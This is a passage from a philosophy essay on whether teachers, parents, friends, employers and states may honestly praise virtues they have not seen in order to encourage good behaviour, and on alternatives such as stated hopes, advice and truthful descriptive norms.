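When a person has done nothing to praise, a speaker can state a hope instead. Alfano would object that hoping for honesty implies that it is in doubt, just as exhortation does. But that depends on how the speaker says it. Passengers don't feel accused when a flight attendant tells them to fasten their seat belts, because she tells everybody. A teacher who tells every class before every test that she hopes they will be honest accuses no one. She could also give her pupils advice, which *How to Guide with Words* (Kim, 2025) treats as a speech act that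 aims to guide deliberation. A pupil who hears why copying is unfair to the others has a reason to be honest that doesn't depend on her self-image.

Trusting the pupils openly keeps most of what is attractive in Miller's example. The teacher still leaves the desks where they are, so her pupils can see that she is relying on them. She only has to drop the claim that she isn't worried. But the honest pupils share the risk, and they never agreed to take it. If others copy, the honest pupils may get lower marks than the cheats.

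The teacher might also discourage copying, without describing anybody's character, by telling the class that most of them did their own homework, if that is true. Miller says the best predictor of whether a student cheats is whether she thinks her classmates do. If most of the class cheated, separating the desks would be a better option.

### Parents, friends, employers and states

Parents have the best case for using generous labels. A four-year-old's character is still forming, so "you're a kind girl" is partly a guess about what she will become, and most parents who say it believe it. Parents also make many decisions for their children without asking them, and few adults would resent learning that their mother had exaggerated their kindness. They might resent it more if she had told them for years that they were fair-minded and, believing her, they had stopped listening to anyone who disagreed.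 As a child grows up and starts to rely on her parents for an accurate view of herself, they have less excuse for inventing one.

Friends have less excuse from the start for praising virtues they don't see. We value a friend's good opinion partly because she knows us well and doesn't have to flatter us. If she praises a man's honesty when she knows he has been misleading his wife, he loses one of the few people who could have pointed it out to him. She can still encourage him by telling him about the good she does see, including good he has overlooked, or by saying she thinks he could be better than he has been.

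An employer's interests often conflict with those of the people he praises. A manager who calls his staff generous shortly before asking them to work unpaid on Saturday stands to gain from the label, and they may find it hard to refuse. Even if they are generous, they might not consent to being praised for this purpose if he explained it. Sarkissian's test should rule out cases like this. An employer can instead thank people for what they have done, ask openly for what he needs and pay for it. He also should not rely on calling his cashiers honest instead of checking the accounts.

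A state knows very little about any particular citizen's character, so it can seldom praise it sincerely. But it can make claims about the whole population, as the television advertisement about American consumers and energy did. Officials can check such a claim with a survey and, if it is true, publish the figures, much as the hotels in one of Thaler and Sunstein's examples tell guests that most people who stayed in their room chose to save water by forgoing daily laundry. If the claim is false and officials make it anyway, they are misleading the people they answer to. Miller's second layer of secrecy then becomes a political problem, because voters can't judge a policy that works only while they don't know about it.

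States can also ask people directly to behave well instead of calling them virtuous. In late 2009, New York's transport authority began running subway announcements asking passengers to offer their seats to elderly, pregnant or disabled people. Alfano suspects that reducing the social distance between passengers would free more seats than giving them reasons does. He may be right, but the authority told passengers what it wanted and why, and nobody had to believe that New Yorkers were already polite.
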